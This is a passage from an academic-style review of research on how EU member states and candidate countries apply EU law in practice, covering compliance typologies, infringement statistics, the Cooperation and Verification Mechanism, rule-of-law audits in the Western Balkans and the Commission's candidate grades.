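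### Four worlds of compliance

The earlier project on the EU-15 had tested two popular explanations of compliance, how much change a directive requires and how many political actors can block it. Neither explained much across all fifteen countries, so the researchers grouped countries by how they typically handle directives. Falkner and Treib added a fourth group, the "world of dead letters", after studying the new member states.

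| World | Passing the law | Applying it | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law observance | Usually on time and correct, even against domestic interests | Good | Denmark, Finland, Sweden |
| Domestic politics | Depends on parties and interest groups | Generally good | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, United Kingdom |
| Dead letters | Depends on parties and interest groups | Poor | Ireland, Italy, Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Slovenia |
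| Transposition neglect | Often nothing happens until the Commission intervenes | Mixed | France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal |

Falkner and Treib moved Ireland and Italy out of the neglect group because, like the newcomers, both fought over directives at home and then enforced them badly. Ireland's labour inspectorate had extremely scarce resources, and Italy's main problem was administrative inefficiency. Italy was a founding member and Ireland had joined in 1973, so decades of membership had not solved these problems.

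The groups describe typical processes and are not meant as grades. They fit the cases partly because the researchers built the groups from those cases and rearranged them when new cases were added. Spain is in a group with generally good enforcement, yet Falkner lists it among six older members with significant problems in at least one aspect of enforcement. The political scientist Dimiter Toshkov tested the original typology statistically, and Falkner, Hartlapp and colleagues replied in *In Search of the Worlds of Compliance* (2007) that his results gave it some support. A reviewer could reasonably use the typology to decide where to look first, but not to predict what a particular ministry will do.

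Falkner and Treib also looked for a "world of revenge", in which new members would stop complying once they had joined. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected implementation to slow significantly, or even halt, when the incentive of membership disappeared. The new members did not slow down in passing laws. Between August 2004 and August 2006, the share of directives for which the Czech Republic had notified national laws rose from 89.9 to 99.6 per cent, and Slovakia's from 92.2 to 99.7 per cent.

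Those figures cover only notification. A better argument against the revenge explanation is that the same obstacles held back both EU and national law, whereas revenge should have hurt EU law more. The finding is still limited because the fieldwork ended about two years after accession, and because a state that had barely enforced its employment law before joining had little enforcement to withdraw afterwards.

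### Empty shells

Before accession, the EU had also demanded new institutions, such as independent civil services and competition authorities. Dimitrova (2010), in *The new member states of the EU in the aftermath of enlargement*, asks what happens to these institutions once the EU can no longer withhold membership. She expects politicians, officials and well-connected businesspeople to bargain over them again. If these groups prefer the new rules, actual practice will come to match them. If they oppose a rule that has no basis in EU law, they can easily repeal it, and Slovakia and Poland did abolish their new civil service authorities. A rule that EU law requires is harder to repeal, so opponents are likely to keep it formally in place as an "empty shell" and carry on informally as before.

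These are hypotheses, and Dimitrova says there was not enough evidence to conclude that adopted rules generally stayed empty. If she is right, an admitting body cannot solve the problem only by making its conditions binding after entry, because a state could still neglect laws it was not allowed to repeal. She suggests looking for supporting rules, such as secondary legislation, action plans and manuals, as a practical sign that a law is being put into practice. This would identify a state that had passed a statute and done nothing more, but it would be less reliable if a ministry had learned to copy manuals as well.

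Trauner (2009), in *Post-accession compliance with EU law in Bulgaria and Romania*, found signs of a similar gap between compliance on paper and in practice. In 2008 Bulgaria became the first member with no overdue directives on the EU's internal market. The Commission, which was still monitoring both countries, suspended €825 million in aid to Bulgaria that year after finding irregularities and fraud. Misusing aid is different from failing to apply directives, however. Trauner relied on existing research, official data and opinion polls, and calls the findings tentative.

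Trauner's figures also show that legal proceedings are easy to misread. In 2007 the Commission sent Romania 195 letters of formal notice, the most in the EU, and sent Bulgaria 80. Such a letter is the first step against a member suspected of breaking EU law. But 186 of Romania's letters and 70 of Bulgaria's were about failing to notify the Commission of national laws, while only two of Romania's and three of Bulgaria's were about applying the law badly.

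### Drinking water in Estonia and Lithuania

Officials who do not enforce a rule may have thought through their reasons. *Not 'dead letters', just 'blind eyes'* (Orru and Rothstein, 2015) examines the EU's Drinking Water Directive through official records, newspapers and more than sixty interviews with regulators, scientists, water companies and civil groups. The Commission reported 98 per cent compliance across old and new members, but governments had to report only on supplies serving more than 5,000 people. Smaller supplies, which in Eastern Europe were often the most contaminated, served 41 per cent of Estonians and 47 per cent of Lithuanians.

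Inspectors in both countries concentrated on the large water supplies that Brussels would see. They were reluctant to punish small companies, which earned too little from water bills to test properly. They also objected to expensive tests for compounds that nobody had used or found locally. A senior Estonian inspector called some requirements "simply absurd". Orru and Rothstein describe this as turning a blind eye, an active way of coping with rules that did not fit local conditions.

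An official who has neglected a duty has a motive to call it absurd, so a reviewer should ask which requirements the inspectors skipped. Skipping a test for a compound that is never present does little harm, but ignoring a contaminated village water supply can do a lot. A reviewer could not have distinguished these cases using only the figures sent to Brussels, and would have needed water samples from supplies below the reporting threshold.

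Lithuania went beyond the EU drinking water directive by monitoring private wells used by pregnant women and children, partly in response to cases of nitrate poisoning. Estonia left the testing of private wells to their owners. Official reports suggested that 65 per cent of Lithuanians got their water from poorly maintained smaller supplies that did not comply with the rules, compared with 30 per cent of Estonians. Orru and Rothstein credit Estonia's better result largely to its use of EU money for pipes and treatment. In the funding period that ended in 2006, Estonia spent 85 per cent of its allocation and Lithuania spent 45 per cent. A reviewer who ranked the two countries by how much their inspectors did would have put Lithuania first, although a larger share of Estonians had safe water.

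## Statistical comparisons of law on paper and law in practice

Statistical studies can compare all the members at once, which interviews about three directives in four countries cannot do. The earliest studies counted laws passed and legal proceedings opened, and the new members mostly did better than the old ones by those measures.

### Laws passed and proceedings opened

Toshkov (2008), in *Embracing European Law*, tracked 119 directives in eight post-communist countries during the eastern enlargement to explain why they adopted EU law so readily. Both political preferences and government capacity affected the chance that a country would transpose a directive on time.

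His doctoral thesis, *Between politics and administration* (Toshkov, 2009), complicates the point about capacity, because speed can be a sign of a weak administration. A weak administration may finish early because it doesn't try to adapt the directive, while a stronger one can spend longer fitting the text to what its politicians want. The thesis also describes a "second wave" after accession, in which countries reopened laws they had dealt with hastily as candidates.

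Once a country has joined, researchers can also count the Commission's proceedings against it. The Commission first sends a letter of formal notice. If that doesn't settle the dispute, it issues a reasoned opinion, a formal demand to end the violation, and may then refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

Knill and Tosun (2009), in *Post-accession transposition of EU law in the new member states*, counted the letters that twelve new members received between 2004 and 2007. Lithuania, Hungary and Slovenia did best, while Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and especially Romania did worst. The failures were related to trade with the EU, bureaucratic capacity and how far a country had aligned its laws before joining. Knill and Tosun suspected that states with trouble writing the laws would have even more trouble applying them. Their guess is reasonable, but the letters can't confirm it because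 nearly all of Romania's in 2007 were about missing notifications. Falkner and Treib also found "dead letters", laws that were adopted but not applied, in Hungary and Slovenia, two of the three best performers.

*Post-Accession Compliance in the Enlarged European Union* (Sedelmeier 2009, conference draft) counted reasoned opinions and court referrals from 2005 to 2009. Lithuania had 30, Slovenia 54 and Hungary 60, compared with 304 for Greece and 334 for Italy. Even Poland, which had the worst record of the eight post-communist states that joined in 2004, had 136, fewer than Germany's 151. The low counts were puzzling because the new members had played no part in writing the rules and generally had weaker administrations, and the EU could no longer threaten to keep them out.

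Sedelmeier considered two reasons why a decline in compliance might have been delayed. The first was that laws passed before accession are hard to undo, so deterioration might appear first in directives with later deadlines. But these accounted for about 48 per cent of infringements in both old and new members. The second was a clause in the accession treaty that allowed the Commission to take special measures against a new member that seriously disrupted the internal market. The clause expired in May 2007, but the eight newcomers received about a fifth fewer reasoned opinions a year in 2007–2009 than in 2005–2006. The number fell more in the older members, by about two fifths, and Poland's rose by 38 per cent. This is good evidence against a general collapse after accession, at least in the violations that the Commission pursued.

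*Larger and more law abiding?* (Börzel and Sedelmeier 2017) extended the comparison to all four rounds of enlargement between 1973 and 2007, using reasoned opinions from 1978 to 2015. It compared the new members in each round with the median older member in the same year, because the amount of EU law and the Commission's habits had changed. The newcomers did better in three of the four rounds. The exception was the southern round of the 1980s, in which Greece, Spain and Portugal had more than twice as many reasoned opinions as the older members by their sixth year of membership.

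The southern and eastern entrants had similar disadvantages, including relative poverty and weak administrations. Börzel and Sedelmeier think the eastern countries did better because the EU had made them adopt its law before they joined. Their regressions give this limited support. The effect of this conditionality was statistically significant in three of six versions, most clearly where they used absolute numbers of infringements, although they warn that simple comparisons of such numbers across periods are misleading. Their variable also marks only which countries went through conditionality, so its effect could reflect anything else those countries had in common. One possibility, suggested in Toshkov's thesis, is that the new telecommunications markets in Central and Eastern Europe needed regulation and had few established national rules for the EU's to displace.

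### Why these counts can flatter a state

Because transposition rates rely on governments' own notifications, a government can get credit for the first measure it reports, even if that measure covers half the directive or is barely relevant to it.

Falkner and colleagues checked the official dates against their own interviews on six labour directives in the EU-15. In the Commission's data, the average delay was 18.5 months. The researchers calculated that states took an average of 34.8 months after the deadline to have an essentially correct law. The two dates differed by more than 28 months on average, which is larger than the difference between the averages because the official date was sometimes too early and sometimes too late. Some governments reported a law long before it was correct, while others had an adequate law but had not yet satisfied the Commission on some small provision.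 For Germany and Belgium, the discrepancies across the six directives added up to more than 200 months per country.

Infringement proceedings are harder for a government to manipulate, but they begin only if the Commission learns of a violation and decides to act. In the cases where Falkner and colleagues thought it should have intervened, the Commission did nothing in 20 per cent and departed from its own internal rules in 59 per cent. Only slightly more than half of the incorrect laws led to proceedings for incorrectness. The Commission pursued no cases in which a state had failed to apply its law, so a government that passed correct laws on time and then ignored them would have had an excellent infringement record.

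Börzel and Sedelmeier accept that bad application is hard to detect, but reply that infringement data include it and that there is no evidence of systematic bias towards particular states. The Commission is allowed to pursue bad application, but we can infer little from that about how often it does. The claim about bias is hard to settle with the Commission's own case files, because they leave out violations that nobody reported. Testing it requires a separate measure of how states apply the law.

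### Expert reports on 27 states

Zhelyazkova and colleagues used their expert evaluations to calculate the share of each directive's main provisions that each state had applied correctly. A state that correctly applied eight of ten relevant provisions would score 0.8. The researchers scored legal conformity in the same way. The evaluations dated from 2007 to 2013 and covered the internal market, the environment, social policy, and justice and home affairs, which includes asylum and migration. At least three people coded the reports independently, and the team dropped cases on which the coders could not agree.

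The Central and Eastern European (CEE) members transposed directives faster than the EU-15, except for Estonia and Poland, and received fewer reasoned opinions for lateness in all four fields. The EU-15 scored slightly higher on the content of their laws and on application in practice, but the differences were not statistically significant. The EU-15 applied directives significantly better only in social policy.

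This is the best evidence that the newcomers were not generally worse at applying EU law, though it is weaker than a comparison of 27 states suggests. Of the 24 directives with evidence on practice, 14 concerned justice and home affairs, and only three each concerned the internal market and the environment. With so few directives, the comparison could easily miss a moderate gap between east and west. The scores also give every provision the same weight, so a state whose courts ignored the shifted burden of proof in discrimination cases would be marked down no more than one that neglected a minor duty to publish information.

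### Capacity and the gap in social policy

Zhelyazkova and colleagues then asked why the western members did better in social policy. Their regressions included how strongly the prime minister's party supported the EU policy, the number of ministers responsible, the complexity of the directive, and the length and timing of the expert report. They first estimated the western advantage without a measure of administrative capacity, then added the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, which measures perceptions of the quality of public services, the civil service and policymaking.

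| Comparison | Observations | Western advantage (standard error) | Effect of government effectiveness (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without government effectiveness | 107 | 0.639 (0.187) | Not included |
| With government effectiveness | 107 | −0.065 (0.223) | 0.724 (0.187) |
| Only states with similar effectiveness | 41 | 0.224 (0.229) | 2.147 (0.705) |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 0.639 means that the odds of a provision being correctly applied were about 1.9 times as high in a western state as in a CEE state. If a CEE state correctly applied 60 per cent of the provisions, an otherwise similar western state would correctly apply about 74 per cent.

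The western advantage disappears once the model includes government effectiveness. This supports the capacity explanation, because if eastern states were especially prone to passing laws for show, they should still trail western states with equally effective governments. Capacity is also a plausible cause because social policy directives burden the public service by requiring states to change court procedures, set up new quasi-judicial bodies and organise talks with unions and civil groups.

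The new members transposed EU law faster than Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, whose governments had similar effectiveness scores, so capacity did not explain their speed. Zhelyazkova and colleagues suggest that the CEE states had become skilled at transposition by passing so much EU law before accession. Sedelmeier reached a similar view after finding, to his surprise, that the combinations of conditions associated with good compliance in the new members included low general capacity. Skill at drafting EU laws does not guarantee that a state has enough inspectors who know how to apply them.

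The fall in the estimated western advantage from 0.639 to −0.065 is weaker evidence about capacity than it appears. The average western effectiveness score was higher than the highest score of any CEE state, so being western and being effective were almost the same thing in the data. Estimates of their separate effects therefore depend heavily on the few western states with weaker administrations. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining western advantage runs from about −0.50 to 0.37, which is consistent with a moderate gap in either direction.

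The third row of the table deals with this problem by comparing eight CEE states with Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. It leaves out Bulgaria and Romania, whose effectiveness was too low to match any western state's, and ten western states whose effectiveness was too high. The western advantage is again insignificant, but only 41 observations remain. The same model implies that each extra introductory paragraph in a directive multiplies the odds of correct application by more than nine. That estimate can't be literally true, and Zhelyazkova and colleagues caution that it rests on very few observations.

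The index may also measure more than capacity. By the World Bank definition that Sedelmeier quotes, government effectiveness includes the civil service's independence from political pressure and the credibility of the government's commitment to its policies. A minister who told inspectors to leave a friend's firm alone would therefore lower the country's score for "capacity". The index also covers the quality of policy implementation, which is close to what the regression is trying to explain. So the result links practice to the general quality of government, but it doesn't show that unwillingness was unimportant. In the 41-observation comparison, support from the prime minister's party was also associated with better practice.

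### Extra rules and stricter rules

Governments seldom copy a directive exactly. In *‘I did it my way’*, Zhelyazkova and Thomann examined how national changes to 17 directives affected practice. They used the same kind of expert reports, covering 277 combinations of directive and country.

They distinguished adding rules from making them stricter. EU law requires states to penalise carriers that bring in migrants without the right papers. Poland and Spain each added three kinds of financial penalty, which left it unclear when each one applied. France's law on equal treatment of men and women, by contrast, went further than the directive by specifying employers' and employees' obligations to negotiate over the pay gap.

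The study's model estimates the chance that experts would find no major problem in practice, and the chance that they would find several.

| National law compared with the directive | No major problem | Several major problems |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules fewer per provision, on average | 74% | 6% |
| Two rules more per provision, on average | 29% | 49% |
| Laxer | 23% | 53% |
| Stricter or more specific | 74% | 7% |

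These figures describe the extremes, and most national laws were somewhere in between. The changes had no significant effect on the chance of having exactly one major problem. The evidence on both the laws and the practice came from expert reports, so an evaluator who found a law confusing might have been more likely to expect trouble with it. Still, the results give an admitting body a reason not to treat a word-for-word copy of its model law as the ideal. In the invented state, an export-control law that specified exactly when the two officers should refuse a licence might work better than the copied text, while one with six overlapping kinds of permit would probably work worse.

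The two studies disagree on which policy field is hardest. Zhelyazkova and colleagues found social policy directives the hardest to apply, whereas Zhelyazkova and Thomann report better compliance with them than with environmental directives. The studies used different scores and controls, and each had evidence on practice for only three environmental directives, so rankings of whole policy fields are not robust.

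### Reconciling the figures with the case studies

The case studies found that four new members often left their laws unapplied, while the statistical studies found that CEE members were mostly no worse than western ones. Both findings can be true, because the gap between law and practice can be just as large in the west. Falkner and Treib also put Ireland and Italy in the "world of dead letters".

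The findings also agree where the subjects overlap. In Zhelyazkova and colleagues' appendix, almost all the social policy directives with evidence on practice prohibit discrimination. One is the Employment Framework Directive, which Falkner and Treib had studied. The statistical gap in social policy is therefore largely a gap in equality law. A reviewer should expect similar trouble in other fields where enforcement depends on victims' complaints, but has less reason to expect it at a telecommunications regulator, for example.

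Toshkov concluded in his thesis that worries about practice in the new members were "real but exaggerated". In the three fields he studied (information society, nature protection and working conditions), practice lagged behind transposition, but the problems were of the same kind and scale as in Western Europe. He found no complete neglect, but even a labour inspectorate that enforced safety rules and ignored working hours would meet that standard. His later article, *Compliance with EU Law in Central and Eastern Europe* (2012), is subtitled "The Disaster that Didn't Happen (Yet)". Börzel and Sedelmeier cite his work from that year on electronic communications, consumer protection and animal welfare, which again found no problem specific to the eastern members.

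The methods may also detect different failures. People in Falkner and Treib's focus groups could describe what happened in hospitals and small firms, which a consultancy covering many countries in one report may have less chance to hear about. If consultants missed such failures more often in the east, where unions and campaign groups were weaker, the statistics would understate the difference between the regions. The scores don't show whether this happened, but an admitting body could find out by sending interviewers to a few states that the consultants had already scored.

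A candidate's poverty or communist past therefore does not necessarily mean that its laws go unapplied. Fast transposition is not reassuring either, because the newcomers' lead in transposing laws did not extend to applying them.

### From members to candidates

Every state in these comparisons of practice was already a member of the EU, so the Commission could take it to court. Toshkov found that this mattered a good deal in the new members, where political leaders seemed to respond to proceedings faster than in the older states. One interviewee told him that no ministry wanted to be the first the court sanctioned. Slovenia set up a special unit to help its ministries deal with infringement cases. Toshkov also doubted that governments tempted to undo parts of the telecommunications reform would comply fully without EU enforcement.

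Candidates do not face infringement proceedings, and withholding membership is a clumsy response to one badly run inspectorate. Reviewers also have no infringement record to consult, so they rely largely on what the government reports and what they find out themselves.

The averages for the CEE members probably don't carry over to today's candidates, because those members had all been reviewed and admitted. Bulgaria and Romania, which joined with weaker administrations, may be a closer guide to the Western Balkans. Toshkov's early evidence suggested that they had more severe implementation problems than the 2004 entrants. They are also the two CEE states that the 41-observation comparison had to leave out.

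The link between the quality of government and practice is more likely to carry over to candidate states. An inspector who doesn't understand equality law won't apply it well before or after accession. Pressure from court proceedings may also have improved daily practice in the member states less than it improved transposition, because the Commission seems to have rarely pursued failures to apply the law.

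The evidence against a decline after accession has a similar limit, because it comes mainly from infringement counts, which could stay low even if inspections became rarer. These counts are also a poor measure of democracy. Börzel and Sedelmeier point out that illiberal governments, such as those they discuss in Hungary and Poland, can keep complying with the acquis and enjoying the benefits of membership while breaking the EU's democratic principles, because the sanctions for doing so are hard to use.

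A body reviewing candidates could still commission the kind of reports that Zhelyazkova and colleagues used. Experts can judge a non-member's laws provision by provision too, if they have access to officials and case files. But the reports in that study were all written at least several years after the transposition deadline, and many of a candidate's laws may not have been in place that long.

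## Audits and reforms of the EU's own accession reviews

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 with serious problems with corruption and their courts, so the Commission kept reviewing them after they joined, under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism. The mechanism had four benchmarks for Romania and six for Bulgaria, and the Commission reported on them regularly.

A government could meet some of these benchmarks on paper. Romania had to set up an agency to check officials' assets and conflicts of interest, which takes a law, a budget and some appointments. But Romania also had to keep conducting professional, non-partisan investigations into high-level corruption. To judge those investigations, the Commission needed to know whom prosecutors were investigating, whom they were not, and why.

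Mendelski (2015), in *The EU's Pathological Power*, argues that the Commission had no sound method for judging either country. He interviewed people from GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption monitor, and SIGMA, an OECD programme that assesses public administration. From these interviews, he reports that the Commission's evaluations in the region left out some of the two bodies' negative findings to make pro-EU reformers look better. The interviewees were anonymous, but other researchers could test the claim by comparing the Commission's reports with GRECO's for the same country and period.

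The Commission closed the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria and Romania in September 2023, more than sixteen years after the two countries joined. The external incentives model would predict such slow progress, because the EU had already granted its largest reward, membership.

### More laws and better-funded courts

Mendelski mainly asked how EU pressure had affected the rule of law in Bulgaria, Romania, Croatia and the Western Balkans. He combined statistics with more than fifty interviews, held between 2011 and 2013 with judges, prosecutors, lawyers, campaigners and European officials.

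He divided the rule of law into four dimensions. Substantive legality means that laws match international standards, and formal legality means that they are clear, consistent and stable enough for people to follow. Judicial capacity covers the courts' money, staff and equipment. Judicial impartiality means that judges decide cases without bribes or political pressure.

| Dimension | Measure (regional average) | Start | End |
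|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive legality | Share of 20 human rights treaties ratified | 0.52 (1998) | 0.74 (2008) |
| Formal legality | Laws passed per year | 77 (1994) | 232 (2013) |
| Judicial capacity | Judicial budget per inhabitant | €14.2 (2002) | €26.1 (2010) |
| Judicial capacity | Judges per 100,000 inhabitants | 26.7 (2002) | 29.5 (2010) |
| Judicial impartiality | Judicial independence, 1–7 | 2.6 (2004) | 3.0 (2012) |
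| Judicial impartiality | Prosecution of abuse of office, 1–10 | 6.1 (2004) | 6.3 (2012) |
| Judicial impartiality | Separation of powers, 1–10 | 7.7 (2004) | 7.1 (2012) |
| Judicial impartiality | Absence of bribes for rulings, 1–7 | 3.8 (2004) | 3.4 (2012) |
| Judicial impartiality | Absence of corruption in courts, 1–5 | 2.2 (2004) | 2.0 (2012) |
| Judicial impartiality | Public trust in courts | 37.2% (2002) | 22.9% (2010) |

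Impartiality scores, where higher is better, fell on four of the six measures, while judicial budgets rose by about 83 per cent. Romania passed 782 laws in 2001, and Bulgaria's yearly total peaked at 210 in 2006, just before it joined. Mendelski concludes that the EU helped to align laws and equip courts but also had what he calls a "pathological" effect, making laws less stable and courts less impartial.

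In his account, governments that face few checks at home rush laws through parliament or rule by emergency decree to meet the EU's demands quickly. Advisers from different countries add provisions that don't fit together, such as the plea bargaining that American and British lawyers promoted in continental legal systems. Politicians then fight for control of new bodies the EU has asked for, such as anti-corruption agencies and councils that appoint judges. The EU sides with whoever favours membership, even when they break the rules it is promoting. If their opponents win power, they put their own people in charge of these bodies and the struggle begins again.

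Two of the episodes he cites fit this account well, and a reviewer with a checklist could have recorded both as reforms. After Bulgaria's Constitutional Court struck down amendments on the judicial council, parliament set up special committees to get around the ruling because the EU wanted the change. Serbia's government used a reorganisation of the courts to remove judges who had criticised it.

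### Did EU pressure make the courts worse?

The number of laws passed is a poor measure of how stable the law is. Mendelski defends it by arguing that most new laws amend old ones. But a candidate has to pass many laws just to adopt the acquis, and the count doesn't distinguish a careful amendment from a contradictory one. Where parliaments ratify treaties by passing a law, the same vote would improve the first row of the table and worsen the second. Mendelski's indicator is also open to his own criticism of the EU and other donors, that they measure progress by the number of new laws, and to Louwerse's objection to counting laws instead of judging their quality.

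The trend also depends on the years chosen. The regional average had already reached 221 laws in 2002, then fell to 159 in 2012 and rose to 232 in 2013. A series ending in 2012 would have shown a fall of more than a quarter over ten years. That fall partly reflects Romania's decline from its peak, since most of the Western Balkan parliaments began passing laws faster only after 2005. Even so, the overall trend is hard to call steady growth.

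The changes in impartiality are mostly small, and the timing of the largest makes it hard to attribute to the EU. Public trust in the courts fell by 14 points, 11 of them between 2002 and 2004, when Bulgaria and Romania were the only countries in the region negotiating membership. The rise in treaty ratification is also hard to attribute to the EU, because it was faster between 1990 and 1994, before the EU had made many demands, than in the decade after 1998.

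The article also doesn't include a comparison with similar countries that the EU left alone. The EU may have been most active where courts were already in trouble. Mendelski acknowledges that separating the EU's influence from domestic causes would take detailed case studies, which the article doesn't include. He also gives the EU partial credit for the better-funded courts, although judicial budgets closely followed economic growth, with a correlation of 0.89.

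Bosnia and Herzegovina provides a rough test of whether hasty legislation is a main cause of political interference in the courts. Its political system gives ethnic communities so many vetoes that parliament passed fewer laws over time, which made its law more stable on Mendelski's measure. If hasty legislation were a main cause, Bosnia should have suffered less interference. Yet in 2020 the Commission still found widespread obstruction of judicial reform there, by politicians and by people inside the judiciary.

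Mendelski's figures are fairly good evidence that a country can align its laws and equip its courts without making judges more impartial. They are much weaker evidence that the EU caused the decline, though the Bulgarian and Serbian episodes show how its demands could contribute to one.

### The auditors' findings

The European Court of Auditors reached a milder version of the same conclusion after examining 20 projects from the EU's €700 million rule-of-law programme, which covered six Western Balkan countries from 2014 to 2020. Serbia received the most, €246 million, and Montenegro the least, €42 million.

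Ten of the 13 finished projects had fully or mostly delivered their planned outputs, typically training courses, draft laws and expert advice. The auditors confirmed that five of the 13 had achieved their intended effects and that three more were on course to do so. They could not assess the other five because final reports were missing or contained too little information about results.

In 2017 independent monitors told the team running an anti-corruption project in Albania to add measurable targets for what the institutions would be able to do. In 2019 the monitors found that the team had ignored this advice. Most of the planned activities took place on schedule, but the auditors still could not say whether those activities had reduced corruption.

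In Serbia, an EU project standardised how courts processed their work, and the backlog in the country's lower courts shrank by 940,649 cases. In the 30 courts that took part directly, it fell from about 1.4 million to 571,000. During the same period, Serbia was supposed to amend its constitution to make judges and prosecutors more independent, but the government put the reform off until after the 2020 election. Associations of judges and prosecutors objected that the government's fourth draft would increase political influence over the courts. Voters approved amendments only in January 2022, after the auditors had finished their work.

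Administrative weakness is a poor explanation for this delay, since a state that can clear nearly a million cases can probably draft a constitutional amendment. The auditors found the same pattern across their sample, with governments strongly supporting projects that gave them training and efficiency but often being less committed to those that would make courts more independent. This is better evidence of unwillingness than stalled reform alone, because the same governments cooperated on one kind of reform and were less committed to the other.

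Clearing the backlog still helped people who had waited years for a ruling, but it doesn't show how courts handle cases against powerful defendants. Some Serbian judges had asked to be excused from cases involving local politicians, citing pressure on themselves and their families. In Montenegro, a reviewer who read only the statute would have found a two-term limit for court presidents, but the council that oversees judges gave seven of them a third term.

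The auditors also criticised the EU for seldom using its aid to press for reform. It could withhold aid when reforms stalled, but the rules on when to do so were unclear. The auditors described a useful exception in Bosnia, whose judicial system had received more than €60 million from the EU over 15 years. The Commission thought that Bosnia's judicial council had shown too little ambition, and in January 2021 the Commission split a planned grant to the council in two and made the second half depend on how well the council carried out the first.

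### The Commission's reply

In its formal reply to the audit, *Risposte della Commissione europea alla relazione speciale della Corte dei conti europea*, the European Commission accepted two of the four recommendations in full. It agreed to set clearer targets for each country and to report better on what projects achieved. It only partly accepted the recommendation to tie funding in other fields, such as farming and roads, to progress on the rule of law. It said it would decide case by case and in proportion to the problem.

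The Commission said it used conditionality cautiously because of its many consequences, but that it had, for example, cut Turkey's yearly allocation from 2017, roughly halved an allocation to Bosnia and rewarded North Macedonia with extra money. It also argued that no single project could overcome a lack of political will, and that doing so required constant high-level dialogue. This is a fair defence of the individual projects, but a weaker defence of a programme that kept paying while political will was lacking.

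The Commission answered the auditors' central finding, that EU support had done little for fundamental reform, by pointing to its own annual reports, which recorded progress on the rule of law in all six countries. Those reports are weak evidence if Mendelski's interviewees were right about them. They were also more mixed than the Commission implied. The auditors noted that the reports showed no progress on freedom of expression in Bosnia, Montenegro or Serbia since 2015.

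The member governments largely agreed with the auditors. In March 2022, they asked the Commission to carry out the recommendations in the Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 01/2022 by the Court of Auditors* (2022). They also noted that the audit had not assessed how the EU's new negotiating method worked in practice.

### Looking at cases before entry

The EU had been trying for some years to assess more than candidates' laws. When Montenegro began talks in 2012, and Serbia in 2014, the member states reserved the right to stop opening or closing any chapter if progress on the two rule-of-law chapters fell behind. They also set interim benchmarks for both countries. On corruption, these covered laws aligned with the EU's, stronger institutions and a record of convictions, with particular attention to senior officials.

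The threat to halt the talks seems to have had some effect. After the Commission mentioned it in its 2014 report on Montenegro, the authorities there dealt with the problem the Commission had raised. But the EU had no guidance on when to use this threat. In 2020 the Commission judged that Serbia's progress was balanced overall, while the Council concluded that Serbia had not done enough to open a new chapter. When the two institutions disagree like this, a candidate cannot easily work out what it has to do.

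At a summit in Sofia in 2018, EU and Balkan leaders agreed on two ways to observe practice more directly. In case-based peer reviews, outside experts study how the authorities handled actual cases. In the trial monitoring, observers follow court proceedings for serious corruption and organised crime. Both can reveal problems that don't appear in statutes or annual totals, such as a prosecutor who leaves out the strongest evidence or a judge who keeps postponing a politician's trial.

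If the ministry picks the files for a peer review, the experts may see only its best work. Trial monitors never see the cases that prosecutors dropped, which may be the important ones in a captured justice system. A reviewer could reduce both problems by drawing cases at random from the full register of complaints, including those that never reached a court. In its reply to the auditors, the Commission said it had made progress on all the Sofia commitments.

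Under the 2020 method, negotiations on a whole cluster of chapters on "fundamentals" open first and close last. The cluster includes public procurement and financial control as well as the courts. A candidate must also meet the interim benchmarks on the rule of law before it can provisionally close other chapters. The Commission had proposed something similar in 2018, asking for concrete results on courts and corruption first, but the member states left it out of their declaration at Sofia.

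This rule gives candidates a strong reason to meet the interim benchmarks, because everything else depends on them. It also makes a single judgement very important, and the governments making it may want the talks to advance for strategic reasons. The auditors considered the method a step in the right direction, but in 2021 it was too new for them to see results.

### How to inflate a track record

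A track record is harder to fake than a statute, but a government that knows what reviewers count can still inflate it. Suppose a candidate's corruption convictions rise from 20 to 100 in two years. The extra 80 could all be of customs officers who took small bribes, while no ministers or mayors are prosecuted. Prosecutors could have split one case against forty people into forty cases. Appeal courts might later overturn half of the convictions, or judges might have mostly given suspended sentences. Transparency International, which the auditors cite, found that people convicted of high-level corruption in the region often received disproportionately light sentences.

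Counting only convictions of senior officials doesn't fully solve the problem. Mendelski describes governments in the region that used anti-corruption bodies to weaken the opposition, critical journalists and independent judges. A former minister's conviction can look excellent in a report but might be evidence of political control over prosecutors.

A genuine reform can also worsen a country's statistics. Albania re-examined the fitness of more than 800 judges and prosecutors, which is known as vetting. The auditors thought Albania had made more progress on judicial independence than any of its neighbours. But vetting disrupted the courts, and the backlog of cases grew. Between 2016 and 2019, the share of Albanians who expected the reforms to do good fell from 71 to 53 per cent. A reviewer who judged courts by the number of cases they cleared would have ranked Serbia well above Albania.

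Totals are more informative if the reviewer fixes the unit of counting in advance and also asks how many complaints came in, what rank the suspects held, which party they belonged to, why prosecutors dropped cases, and which verdicts were upheld on appeal. Even then, a capable new prosecutor's office may have few final judgments at first, because a complicated case can take several years. A reviewer would have to read the office's open files to distinguish it from an idle one.

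### What a grade combines

The Commission's annual reports give each candidate two verbal grades per chapter. One describes its level of preparation on a five-step scale: early stage, some level, moderate level, good level and well advanced. The other describes its progress over the past year. The news site European Western Balkans converted the levels of preparation into numbers from 1 to 5 in *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate* (2026), which covers the reports the Commission published on 4 November 2026.

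| Country | Average level of preparation, 2026 | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 3.98 | Up from 3.45; higher in 21 of 33 chapters |
| Albania | 3.31 | Up from 2.8; higher in 20 chapters |
| North Macedonia | 3.13 | Very limited progress |
| Serbia | 3.13 | Very limited progress; lower grades for education and culture, and for freedom of expression |
| Kosovo | 2.11 | None |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1.67 | None |

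These averages help to show movement but can mislead. They give statistics the same weight as the courts, and they count the step from "early stage" to "some level" as equal to the one from "good level" to "well advanced". Serbia and North Macedonia have the same score for different reasons. Serbia's government had responded to student-led protests in ways that the Commission described as backsliding, while North Macedonia had not yet adopted constitutional amendments it had promised.

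The Commission's grades also combine law and practice, so a "moderate" could mean good laws that nobody applies or poor laws that officials apply faithfully. Readers have to check the text behind the grade to find out which. The Financial Action Task Force, which reviews controls on money laundering, avoids this problem by grading law and practice separately.

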